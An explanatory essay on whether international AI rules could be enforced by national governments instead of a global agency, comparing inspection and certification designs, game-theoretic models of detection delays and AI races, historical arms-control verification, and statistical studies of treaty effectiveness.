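# Can national enforcement of international AI rules replace a global regulatory body?

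## The choice between a global agency and national enforcement

International AI regulation means rules that governments agree on for how people may build and use artificial intelligence. Most proposals for strict rules concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop these systems. The proposed rules usually apply to compute, meaning the chips and the number of calculations used to train or run a system. A few factories make the chips, which inspectors can count far more easily than ideas or software.

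Governments that agree on international AI rules must still decide who checks compliance and who acts on violations. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an agency to do this, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea. Klein and Patrick thought the search for a single institution had faded within a year (*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). By the autumn of 2026, heads of government and leaders of AI companies were again calling for some kind of global body. The alternative is for states to agree on the rules and each enforce them at home. Current proposals do not settle the choice. A November 2026 Biometric Update article, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, lists as an open question whether an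 international body would have its own enforcement powers.

### Four jobs, and two meanings of enforcement

The word "regulation" covers four jobs: writing the rules, verifying compliance (collecting and assessing evidence on whether a party keeps the rules), judging whether the evidence amounts to a breach, and punishing the breach. For a speed limit, these jobs are done by a legislature, a traffic officer, a court and a bailiff respectively.

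Agreements between states often leave one of these jobs to nobody. The START treaties, which reduced American and Russian nuclear arsenals, provided for inspections, satellite monitoring and exchanges of data. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the commission overseeing them consisted of American and Russian officials and decided by consensus. Either country could therefore block a ruling against it. When Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023, the commission could not overrule it.

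*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an AI agreement into rules, technical mechanisms for checking compliance, and an institution that enforces the rules, settles disputes and penalises violations. This division suits the paper, which covers only the technical part, but it is too coarse for choosing between a global agency and national enforcement, because one body may judge a breach while others punish it.

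"Enforcement" has two meanings. In national enforcement, each state writes the agreed rules into its own law and applies them to the people and firms under its jurisdiction. In enforcement between states, other states act against a state that breaks the agreement, through measures such as sanctions, exclusion from trade, or force. A government can faithfully enforce the rules within its jurisdiction and still break the agreement itself. For example, it might fine every company that trains a model without permission while its defence ministry trains one in secret.

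The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports similar exclusions across its sample. It leaves defence out of its survey because governments often do not publish the rules they apply there, so an outsider who finds no rule cannot tell whether it is secret or does not exist.

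### What people have proposed

The fullest catalogue of proposals is a literature review by Maas and Villalobos, *International AI Institutions*, which sorts forty-nine proposed AI bodies into seven models by what each body would do:

1. build scientific consensus;
2. build political consensus and set norms;
3. coordinate policy and regulation;
4. enforce standards or restrictions;
5. stabilise relations and respond to emergencies;
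6. conduct joint research;
7. distribute benefits or access.

A scientific panel or a fund for poorer countries could exist however the rules are enforced, so the dispute here is mostly about coordination and enforcement. The enforcement model includes export-control lists, licensing and registers of key materials as well as inspection, and a body can fit the model without having the power to punish anyone. The review also describes two routes that need no new organisation: strong national laws with effects abroad, and treaties that set shared expectations without creating a body to run them. Maas and Villalobos found that most of the proposals were vague about which powers an institution would need.

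### Five designs and one rule

To compare those powers, this section applies one rule to five designs: "no AI training run above 10^26 operations without a prior independent safety test". A training run is the computation that produces a model, and operations are the calculations in it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the rule would start to apply at roughly twenty-five times that size. A firm breaks the rule if it skips the test or understates the size of its run. A government breaks it if it does the same in its own laboratory or knowingly lets a favoured company do so.

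The most centralised design is a supranational body, an organisation whose decisions bind states or firms directly, without each state's consent to each decision. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, wants companies to get an international agency's approval before starting training runs above a certain size. The body's own inspectors would look for breaches by firms and governments, and it could order either to stop. To enforce such orders in extreme cases, a proposal by Nindler, one of those collected by Maas and Villalobos, relies on the UN Security Council's power to authorise force. But the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, each hold a veto there and could block action against themselves. Some writers would go further and let one international project do all the dangerous training. Any other run above the limit would then be a violation, whether or not the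 model had been tested. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that such a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty.

An inspecting agency has narrower powers. It checks and reports on compliance but leaves punishment to states, as the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) do. National regulators would license the training run and would normally be the first to catch a firm that skipped the test. The agency's inspectors would compare what a country declared with what happened in its data centres, which could expose a firm the regulator had missed or a government that was concealing violations. They would report to the member states, which would decide whether to impose sanctions. Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), propose an organisation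 that would set standards, help states apply them and might also monitor compliance. They doubt that it could keep its standards reliable at the present rate of AI progress, or get states to adopt them without agreement on the risks.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines joint inspection with heavy reliance on the member states themselves. It is much stricter than the example rule, since it prohibits training above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. It is governed by a council that starts with only the United States and China. Inspectors have continuing physical access to chips, while member countries' intelligence and police services search for undeclared ones. Members first impose sanctions and visa bans as penalties, then disrupt a dangerous project if those fail.

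Under jurisdictional certification, which Trager, Harack and colleagues worked out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), an international body certifies that a state regulates AI adequately. Only the national regulator deals with a firm that skips a safety test. The international body checks whether the regulator does its job, and a country that fails to enforce its rules loses its certificate. Other countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from that country, and could also stop exporting specialised hardware to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) makes the loss of chips the main penalty. Certification gives outsiders a way to catch a government that shields its firms, because weak enforcement leaves traces in licences and court records. It is much less useful against a secret government project, and its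 designers limited it to civilian AI.

States could also agree on the rule without creating an international body. Each would police its own firms and watch the others from outside through national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence. If one government found that another had made an untested run, it could protest, impose sanctions, or start an untested run itself. Fear of that last response might be enough to keep every state compliant.

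The weak point of this design is that outsiders can see too little. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If training used 40 per cent of that, 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days, so a government willing to wait that long could complete the forbidden training run in a data centre near the limit of what satellites reliably detect. Satellite images of a large data centre also can't show whether anyone tested the model first.

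In the last design, there is no international agreement. Each country makes its own rules, and a firm breaks the law only where a law exists. A government that trains an untested model violates no international commitment. National rules can still have effects abroad. A government with a large market can require the safety test of every company that wants to sell there, and a country that controls a critical part of the chip supply can refuse to export it. Only a few governments have these powers.

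### What "replace" could mean

The best-known global agencies inspect and report, but they don't act as a world police force. States already punish violations, so national enforcement would not replace a global body in that role. After Iran's secret nuclear programme was discovered in 2002, states imposed the sanctions and negotiated the 2015 deal, and one state, the United States, weakened the deal by leaving it.

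The phrase "an IAEA for AI" adds to the confusion. In 2023, OpenAI proposed an authority that could restrict how widely companies deploy a system, which goes well beyond reporting to governments. People who support or oppose "an IAEA for AI" may therefore have in mind a body quite unlike the IAEA. Supporters of an inspecting agency and supporters of national enforcement can agree that national regulators should license training runs and that other states should impose sanctions. They disagree about whether foreign inspectors may enter a data centre, and about whose finding counts when two governments disagree about what happened inside.

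### The arguments on each side

The argument for leaving enforcement to states begins with sovereignty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that governments may revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other fields, so they will want a plausible way out of any agreement. Governments are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty.

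States can also act fast. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The IAEA, by comparison, took forty years from its founding to acquire its stronger inspection powers. But the speed of the US order had drawbacks. According to Biometric Update, the episode raised questions about the evidence for the order and how anyone could review it.

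National enforcement also protects company secrets better, because fewer foreigners see a company's methods. A global body would be difficult to create. Nabil observes in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that China, Russia and the United States broadly agree that nuclear proliferation is harmful, while even scientists disagree about the long-term risks of AI. When the UN General Assembly took up a mild, non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2023, five countries voted against it and eight abstained.

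Supporters of a global agency doubt that governments will reliably enforce the rules against their own companies. A government that hopes its company will win a race has a motive to overlook a skipped safety test, and a regulator who answers to that government may find it hard to object. Klein and Patrick expect several overlapping institutions rather than a single agency, but they still call for backstops where governments cannot or will not regulate. National enforcement also makes it hard for other countries to judge accusations between rivals. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, or the reverse, third countries would have to weigh the accuser's motives along with its satellite pictures, and they might reasonably decline to join in sanctions. Neutral inspectors could give them firmer evidence. Most countries also lack satellites or intelligence services able to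 check such a claim, so under an agreement that relied on national technical means, they would have to take the word of the strongest members.

The arguments for national enforcement and for a global agency conflict less than their advocates suggest. Speed and commercial secrecy matter most when a regulator deals with a firm, while neutrality matters most when one government suspects another. Dividing the work between national regulators and a global agency could therefore satisfy much of both arguments, unless the major powers refuse to admit inspectors at all. The sovereignty argument is strongest on the question of inspections.

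### What the evidence can settle

Theory can identify the conditions under which states keep an agreement without anyone to enforce it, but it cannot show that AI meets them. Statistical studies cover many treaties at once, but states tend to join the treaties they already mean to keep, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. Histories of nuclear, chemical, biological and civil regimes show who did each job and where the arrangement failed, though their lessons apply to AI only as far as it resembles the older technology. Maas and Villalobos cite one critic, Stewart, who argues that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems the way they safeguard nuclear material.

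*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If that finding holds for AI, it affects all five designs, and an agency would fare no better than national enforcement because the major powers would accept neither. Technical studies can establish what an inspector or a satellite can detect, but Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, so their results apply only where governments have already granted access.

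The most direct evidence comes from AI laws now in operation, which are still new. These laws can show whether a state enforces rules on its own firms, but they exclude defence, so they provide almost no evidence of whether it would enforce rules on itself.

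## Theory: when agreements between states hold without an enforcer

States can keep an agreement without any authority above them if each expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Such an agreement is called self-enforcing. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives the conditions for this. A central one is that the parties discover cheating and respond to it quickly.

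### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states have agreed to a restriction, such as keeping their training runs below a limit, and each can comply or secretly cheat. In each round, a state receives T if it cheats while the other complies, R if both comply, P if both cheat, and S if it complies while the other cheats. T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. If there is only one round, cheating gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and receive P, although both would prefer R.

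Repetition can change the outcome, because cheating today may end cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each state complies until it discovers a breach and then cheats for good, a strategy called a grim trigger. Let k be the number of periods before the victim discovers the breach and responds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period's payoff compared with this period's. A state that always complies earns R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheater earns T for k periods and P ever after, which comes to [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Compliance pays at least as well when

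δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator on the right is a state's gain per period from cheating, and the denominator is its loss per period once the other side responds. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.5 and permanent compliance is worth 30.

| Periods before discovery (k) | δ^k | Total value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 20.8 | Yes |
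| 6 | 0.531 | 28.7 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.478 | 30.9 | No |
| 8 | 0.430 | 32.8 | No |

The agreement holds if detection takes six periods but fails if it takes seven. Less patient governments need faster detection. With δ = 0.8, the agreement fails if detection takes more than three periods. A government that expects to lose office soon might discount the future that heavily.

### What an inspector adds without any power to punish

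Suppose satellites and spies would take eight periods to find a violation, while inspectors on the ground would take three. Each state does better by cheating if there are no inspectors, but with them compliance is worth 30 and cheating only 20.8. Inspectors make cheating unprofitable because the other state can respond sooner, even though the inspectors themselves impose no penalty. This is the basic theoretical case for an inspecting agency that leaves punishment to states.

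*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an AI race between two blocs. In its simple model, stability depends on how much defecting first improves a side's chance of winning. If verification works almost in real time, a defector would have to complete a decisive step very quickly, perhaps within hours.

However, k runs until the victim acts, so finding a breach is not enough. According to NIPP (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank sceptical of arms control, Washington is usually reluctant to act on known violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. That is a critic's generalisation, but in the model such reluctance would make an agreement harder to sustain. Suppose the other state has only a 60 per cent chance of punishing a breach it discovers, and never punishes a breach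 it has let pass. With the numbers above, the agreement then holds only if discovery takes a single period. An agency could therefore detect breaches much faster and still fail to deter a government that expects its rivals to leave them unpunished.

### When a lead cannot be reversed

In the basic model, punishment always brings the cheater's payoff back down to P. But a state that secretly built a far more capable AI system might gain an advantage that its rival could never undo. If the cheater then went on receiving T for ever, cheating would be worth 50 and compliance 30. Greater patience wouldn't make compliance the better choice, because a government that cares more about the future also puts more value on a permanent lead. Inspectors therefore have to find a secret programme before its advantage becomes permanent.

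The time a cheater needs to catch up may shrink even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, both of which pause their work on more capable AI. Their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months, so a secret programme launched later in the pause has more computing power. At the start, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. After a year of full compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

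Gan then works out whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a secret programme. In this version of the game, complying is worthwhile if the probability of catching a cheater in time is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as before. With Gan's payoffs (T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1.0), that threshold is about 32 per cent. Keeping the probability that high takes more intensive monitoring as the available time shrinks, until the monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months.

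Agreements are harder to sustain between close rivals. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the main example's monitoring cost, no agreement is possible between such countries, though one could start at half that cost. Gan wrote the paper partly to test Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause by the United States and China. On these numbers, a pause that long would need cheaper monitoring or better terms, such as a verified commitment by both countries to do equal safety research. That commitment lengthens the agreement in the main example to 25.5 months.

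These dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs without evidence on how governments value survival or strategic control, and the model has no false alarms. It also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, even though in Gan's simulation a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of capability first. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any specific date, but it depends on chip stocks continuing to grow. If a treaty also limited new chips, the window would shrink more slowly.

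Gan's model has another weakness. The punishment for cheating is to resume the race, and that threat is credible only if a government would rather race than stay paused. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the payoffs with the scenario's own estimate of an 80 per cent chance of global catastrophe in a full race, the leader would rather stay paused and let the follower go ahead. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

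Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that the danger of a race can also help an agreement. They model two companies that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest possible speed of AI development. If either company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate h whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Whether the companies can agree to stay level with safety research then depends on h:

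- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain the slower pace, however quickly each sees what the other is doing. Racing is worth more to them than joint restraint.
- If h lies between that value and (1 − g)α, restraint lasts only if each company learns of the other's progress within a maximum delay.
- If h is at or above (1 − g)α, restraint can last at any delay, because keeping to the slower pace is worthwhile without a threat of retaliation.

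With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. An inspector matters in the middle case. A company that races in secret for a time L builds a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even after its rival starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten this secret period. The evaluator would need access and a way to report, but no power to fine or stop anyone.

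### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back than race as long as the other does too. In the notation above, R is then larger than T, so the right side of the condition is negative and a state does better by complying, however long detection takes. On this view, an agreement would seldom need strong enforcement. The paper contrasts this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

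States in a trust dilemma can still end up racing out of fear. Suppose a state gets 3 if both comply (R), 2.5 if it alone cheats (T), 1 if both cheat (P) and 0 if it alone complies (S). In a single round, it complies only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that the other will. Inspectors could provide that confidence. They would only have to reassure each government that the other is complying, which is easier than deterring a government determined to cheat.

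*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two superpowers that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The choice depends mainly on how bad each government thinks a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If both think it is bad enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If they think it is less bad, both may pause if they trust each other, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it, or both may race. Racing is most likely when the two are almost level and the winner takes everything.

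The preprint argues, citing expert statements, government actions and polls, that a pause is becoming more plausible because concern about AI is rising. But expert and public concern doesn't necessarily show what a government would choose after a rival's breakthrough. The preprint also doesn't model repeated rounds in which a state could discover and punish cheating. It is more useful for showing that the need for enforcement depends on what governments believe about the danger. If Washington and Beijing disagree about that, one may see a trust dilemma where the other sees a race worth winning.

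Faster detection can even make restraint less likely. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models companies that can stop developing AI but can never restart. When news of a rival's stop travels very slowly, both may race until disaster, because neither expects that stopping would lead the other to stop in time. When news travels faster, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. If the companies trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in transparency can therefore destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, while a larger improvement restores it. An AI treaty would probably allow states to resume work, so the result may not apply, but it gives a reason to prefer agreements in which both sides stop on the same date.

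### Why states refuse inspectors

States rarely agree to inspections, despite their usefulness. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspections reveal too much. In their model, one state could build weapons and another could respond by arming or attacking. A deal needs enough monitoring to make secret arming unattractive. But monitoring may also reveal where the inspected state is weak, and beyond some point the other side would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating.

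Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict between transparency and security, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. If a state knew at once that its rival had started arming, the rival would be no further ahead than if there were no agreement. This partly answers the problem of irreversible leads. Cheating on an AI agreement is attractive because it stays secret for a time, and near-instant detection would remove that secrecy if governments could accept the exposure.

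Verification can fail badly when inspections also threaten a ruler's security, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN inspection body called UNSCOM searched the country for banned weapons. To verify that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors had to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq obstructed inspections of such places even after it had suspended its programmes. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

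Between the world wars, the great powers reached agreements on weapons they could monitor without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the naval treaties of Washington and London did not provide for inspections. Limits on aircraft failed, partly because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military models. Verifying those limits would have required inspections, which Britain opposed because it feared revealing how small its military stocks had become.

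In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify missile limits while restricting what inspectors could learn. The United States first proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed more limited visits. The Americans also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

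Coe and Vaynman support their argument with records of what officials feared, which are better evidence than a match between theory and outcome alone. They note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending.

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They argue that the prospects for agreement depend most on how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Agreements are hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors must then look closely at many places that hold other secrets.

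Frontier AI appears to be near this difficult end. The same chips can run a customer-service product or a weapons programme, and a data centre may hold company secrets, customers' data and military work. But large data centres and chip factories, like battleships, take a long time to build and are hard to hide. Limits on hardware should therefore be easier to agree on than limits on what the hardware does, although an agreement on safety tests would need both. How far technical tools can check the work without exposing it is a question for the engineering studies.

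### Could a neutral agency keep the secrets?

An inspecting agency might ease the trade-off if its inspectors could see whatever they needed but told other governments only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would in principle remove the conflict altogether. In practice, it works only if both sides believe that the agency will report a violation and that the other side's spies will not infiltrate it. The United States reportedly used UNSCOM to gather intelligence in Iraq, which gave other governments a reason to distrust such bodies.

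Filtering evidence through an agency also makes it harder to convince the governments that must punish violations. If the agency reports only that a country broke the limit, other governments have to impose costly sanctions without seeing the evidence, but publishing the evidence may reveal the secrets the agency promised to protect. An AI agency could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a few facts it may disclose, such as the number of chips and the size of a training run. It would still depend on its reputation to be believed about everything else.

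In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal attribute the appeal of these organisations to centralisation and independence. Centralisation gives states a permanent staff and a single place to do shared work, while independence lets the organisation act with some autonomy from its members. A joint commission run by two rivals, like the one under the START treaties, offers centralisation without independence. Governments can pool their satellite images without an agency, but they cannot supply a neutral witness, so for AI, independence is harder to replace by national means.

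### Does high compliance mean that a treaty works?

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly intend to keep their treaties. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change domestic practice, rather than to the deliberate choice that the models so far assume. They preferred clearer rules, technical help and discussion to sanctions. On this view, a country that reports an AI training run late may simply have an understaffed regulator, and other states would do better to send experts than to cut off its supply of chips.

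Harsh punishment is also dangerous when evidence is ambiguous. In the worked example, if complying states face a 5 per cent chance each period of a false alarm that permanently ends the agreement, the value of compliance falls from 30 to about 24. A body that could investigate an alarm before any state retaliated would prevent some of this loss, even if no state ever cheated.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with treaties so often because the treaties require so little of them. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

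For example, suppose each of two states reduces a dangerous activity by c units, which lowers its own payoff by c² and raises the other's by 4c. Then T = 4c, R = 4c − c² and P = 0, so the right side of the condition is c/4. Let δ = 0.9. If each state cuts one unit, each gains 3, and cooperation holds with a detection delay of up to thirteen periods. If each cuts two units, each gains 4, the maximum, but cooperation holds only with a delay of up to six periods. The less demanding treaty would therefore have a better compliance record but achieve less.

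The two accounts can both be right about different rules. A duty to test large models before training might take a developer some time and money, and states could comply with it mostly for the reasons Chayes and Chayes describe. A duty to stop training more capable models could make a government lose its lead over a rival, so Downs and colleagues' warning would apply much more strongly. Good compliance with mild AI rules would therefore be weak evidence that national enforcement could sustain a pause.

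### Punishment by exclusion

States can respond to a breach without committing the same breach themselves. *Outcasting* (2011), by Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, describes how international law often works by shutting violators out of the benefits of cooperation. In the World Trade Organization, for example, a panel decides whether a country has broken the rules, but the organisation doesn't collect fines or send police. If the violation continues, the injured country may raise tariffs against the violator.

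Exclusion can sustain agreements that the threat of renewed racing would not. In the first example, a discovered cheater's payoff fell to P = 1. If other states also cut off trade worth 2 in each period, it would fall to −1. The right side of the condition would then drop from 0.5 to 0.333, so the agreement could tolerate a detection delay of ten periods instead of six. Exclusion could also make a threat credible in Gan's most dangerous scenario, because the leader could stop selling chips to the follower without restarting a race that it expects to end in catastrophe.

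The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals used trade restrictions in this way, and jurisdictional certification would apply the idea to AI. Both need a body or procedure to decide who has broken the rules, because governments might otherwise use accusations as a pretext for protecting their own industries. States that exclude others also lose sales, and each would prefer that the others bear that loss.

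Exclusion is a limited punishment when the main benefit of an agreement is a lower risk of catastrophe, because other states cannot deny a violator the safety that their own restraint provides. They can withhold only separate benefits, such as chips and access to their markets, and this threat works only if the violator still needs them. A small country that imports all its advanced chips has much to lose, but a major power with its own chip industry and a large home market has less. Once a secret programme has given that power a decisive lead, losing trade may no longer matter to it.

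## Statistical studies of whether treaties change what states do

Game theory gives conditions under which states would keep an agreement without an enforcer. Statistical studies compare the behaviour of states that joined existing treaties with that of states that did not. The largest of these studies favours treaties with penalties for violators, but it has much less evidence on penalties than its size suggests.

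### Fifty-three treaties compared

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records for quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. They found 224 studies, of which 82 reported results in enough detail to pool. Those 82 contained 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

The studies measured things as different as trade flows and torture, so the researchers needed a common scale. They counted an effect as positive if it went in the direction the treaty intended, and converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). A study finding that a treaty lowered emissions by 4 per cent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, would score 2, while one finding a reduction of 8 per cent, with a standard error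 of 8 points, would score only 1. A high score means that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small.

Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the pooled results were statistically indistinguishable from no effect. This does not show that these treaties fail. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a briefing for policymakers, that many of them may not have been studied rigorously enough.

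Some studies found the opposite of a treaty's intended effect. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. Although the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was not about children, one of its largest measured effects was a reduction in child labour. On the Convention Against Torture, one study found less torture a year after governments signed, and another found more. Hoffman and his co-authors suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

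The study then compared four kinds of provision in treaties outside trade and finance. Transparency provisions require states to share information, oversight provisions monitor states, complaint provisions let someone bring a grievance, and enforcement provisions penalise violations. In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier defines enforcement as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can deliver. Only enforcement provisions were associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without them.

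This finding gives only limited support for including formal penalties in an AI agreement, because it rests on comparing two environmental treaties with 31 others. According to *More harm than good*, a report on the study in the Indian magazine *Down To Earth*, two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement provisions, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The finding may be right, but the study includes no security treaty with formal penalties, and an AI agreement between rival powers would be much closer to a security treaty than to an environmental one.

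The researchers planned the comparison in advance. Their published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists enforcement among the subgroups to examine, which makes it less likely that they found the result by trying many comparisons until one worked. But the protocol describes enforcement more broadly, including pressure that states apply themselves, such as public shaming. The narrower definition leaves out most enforcement between states.

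The result for oversight seems to contradict the theoretical case for inspectors, which is that they let other states respond to cheating sooner. That case assumes that cheating hurts other states and that they have some way to respond. When a government tortures its own citizens, other governments lose little by ignoring a report about it. Oversight includes both committees that read reports on torture and agencies that count nuclear material, so an average across the two is a poor guide to what inspectors could do for AI.

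Treaties negotiated in smaller groups seemed to work better, which is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement that starts with a few countries. In *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, his summary for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman reports much smaller effects when researchers measured from ratification than from signing, and none when they measured from a treaty's entry into force. He takes this as evidence that negotiation and social pressure change behaviour more than the legal obligation does. If he is right, this weakens the case for national enforcement, which usually begins only when a state turns the treaty into domestic law. But the same pattern would appear if governments changed their policy first and signed afterwards.

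### Why members may look better than they are

States choose which treaties to join, which makes it difficult to measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. Suppose 30 of 100 states want a certain weapon, and a treaty bans it. Sixty of the 70 uninterested states join, and all 30 interested states stay out. None of the 60 members then seeks the weapon, while 30 of the 40 non-members (75 per cent) do. The treaty appears to have stopped its members from seeking the weapon, although the same 30 states would have sought it without the treaty.

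The standard dispute over this selection problem concerns a commitment in the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had made the promise were more likely to leave such payments free. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the commitment mostly screened governments rather than constraining them, because those that made it were already the most likely to comply. When she corrected for differences between governments that researchers could not observe directly, most of the apparent effect disappeared.

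Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a government may sign a treaty only because it expects to comply, and still find it harder to change course later because it signed. They also objected that von Stein's correction relied on strong assumptions about statistical distributions, and that her method would not reliably approach the true answer even with unlimited data. In their view, selection bias explained little of the gap between the two estimates.

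Screening has some value of its own. If two governments would each hold back on AI as long as the other did, a signature that only a willing government would give could reassure them both. But a government's signature is weak evidence of its intentions if governments that plan to break the treaty can sign it without serious consequences, as happened with the torture convention.

Later studies often try to correct for selection by matching, which means comparing members with non-members that are otherwise similar. Suppose again that the treaty changes nothing, and that 40 of the 100 states have a hostile neighbour. Twenty-four of those 40 want the weapon, compared with six of the other 60. This time governments ignore their weapons plans when deciding whether to join, but those with hostile neighbours join less often.

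| | Members seeking the weapon | Non-members seeking the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| No hostile neighbour | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Hostile neighbour | 6 of 10 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| All states | 11 of 60 (18%) | 19 of 40 (48%) |

The treaty has no effect in this example. Matching states by whether they have hostile neighbours shows this, while a simple comparison makes the treaty look effective. But matching works here only because the researcher knows which states have hostile neighbours. In the first example, governments stayed out of the treaty because they secretly wanted the weapon. Matching on neighbours would not have helped there, because no treaty member, with or without hostile neighbours, would have been seeking the weapon.

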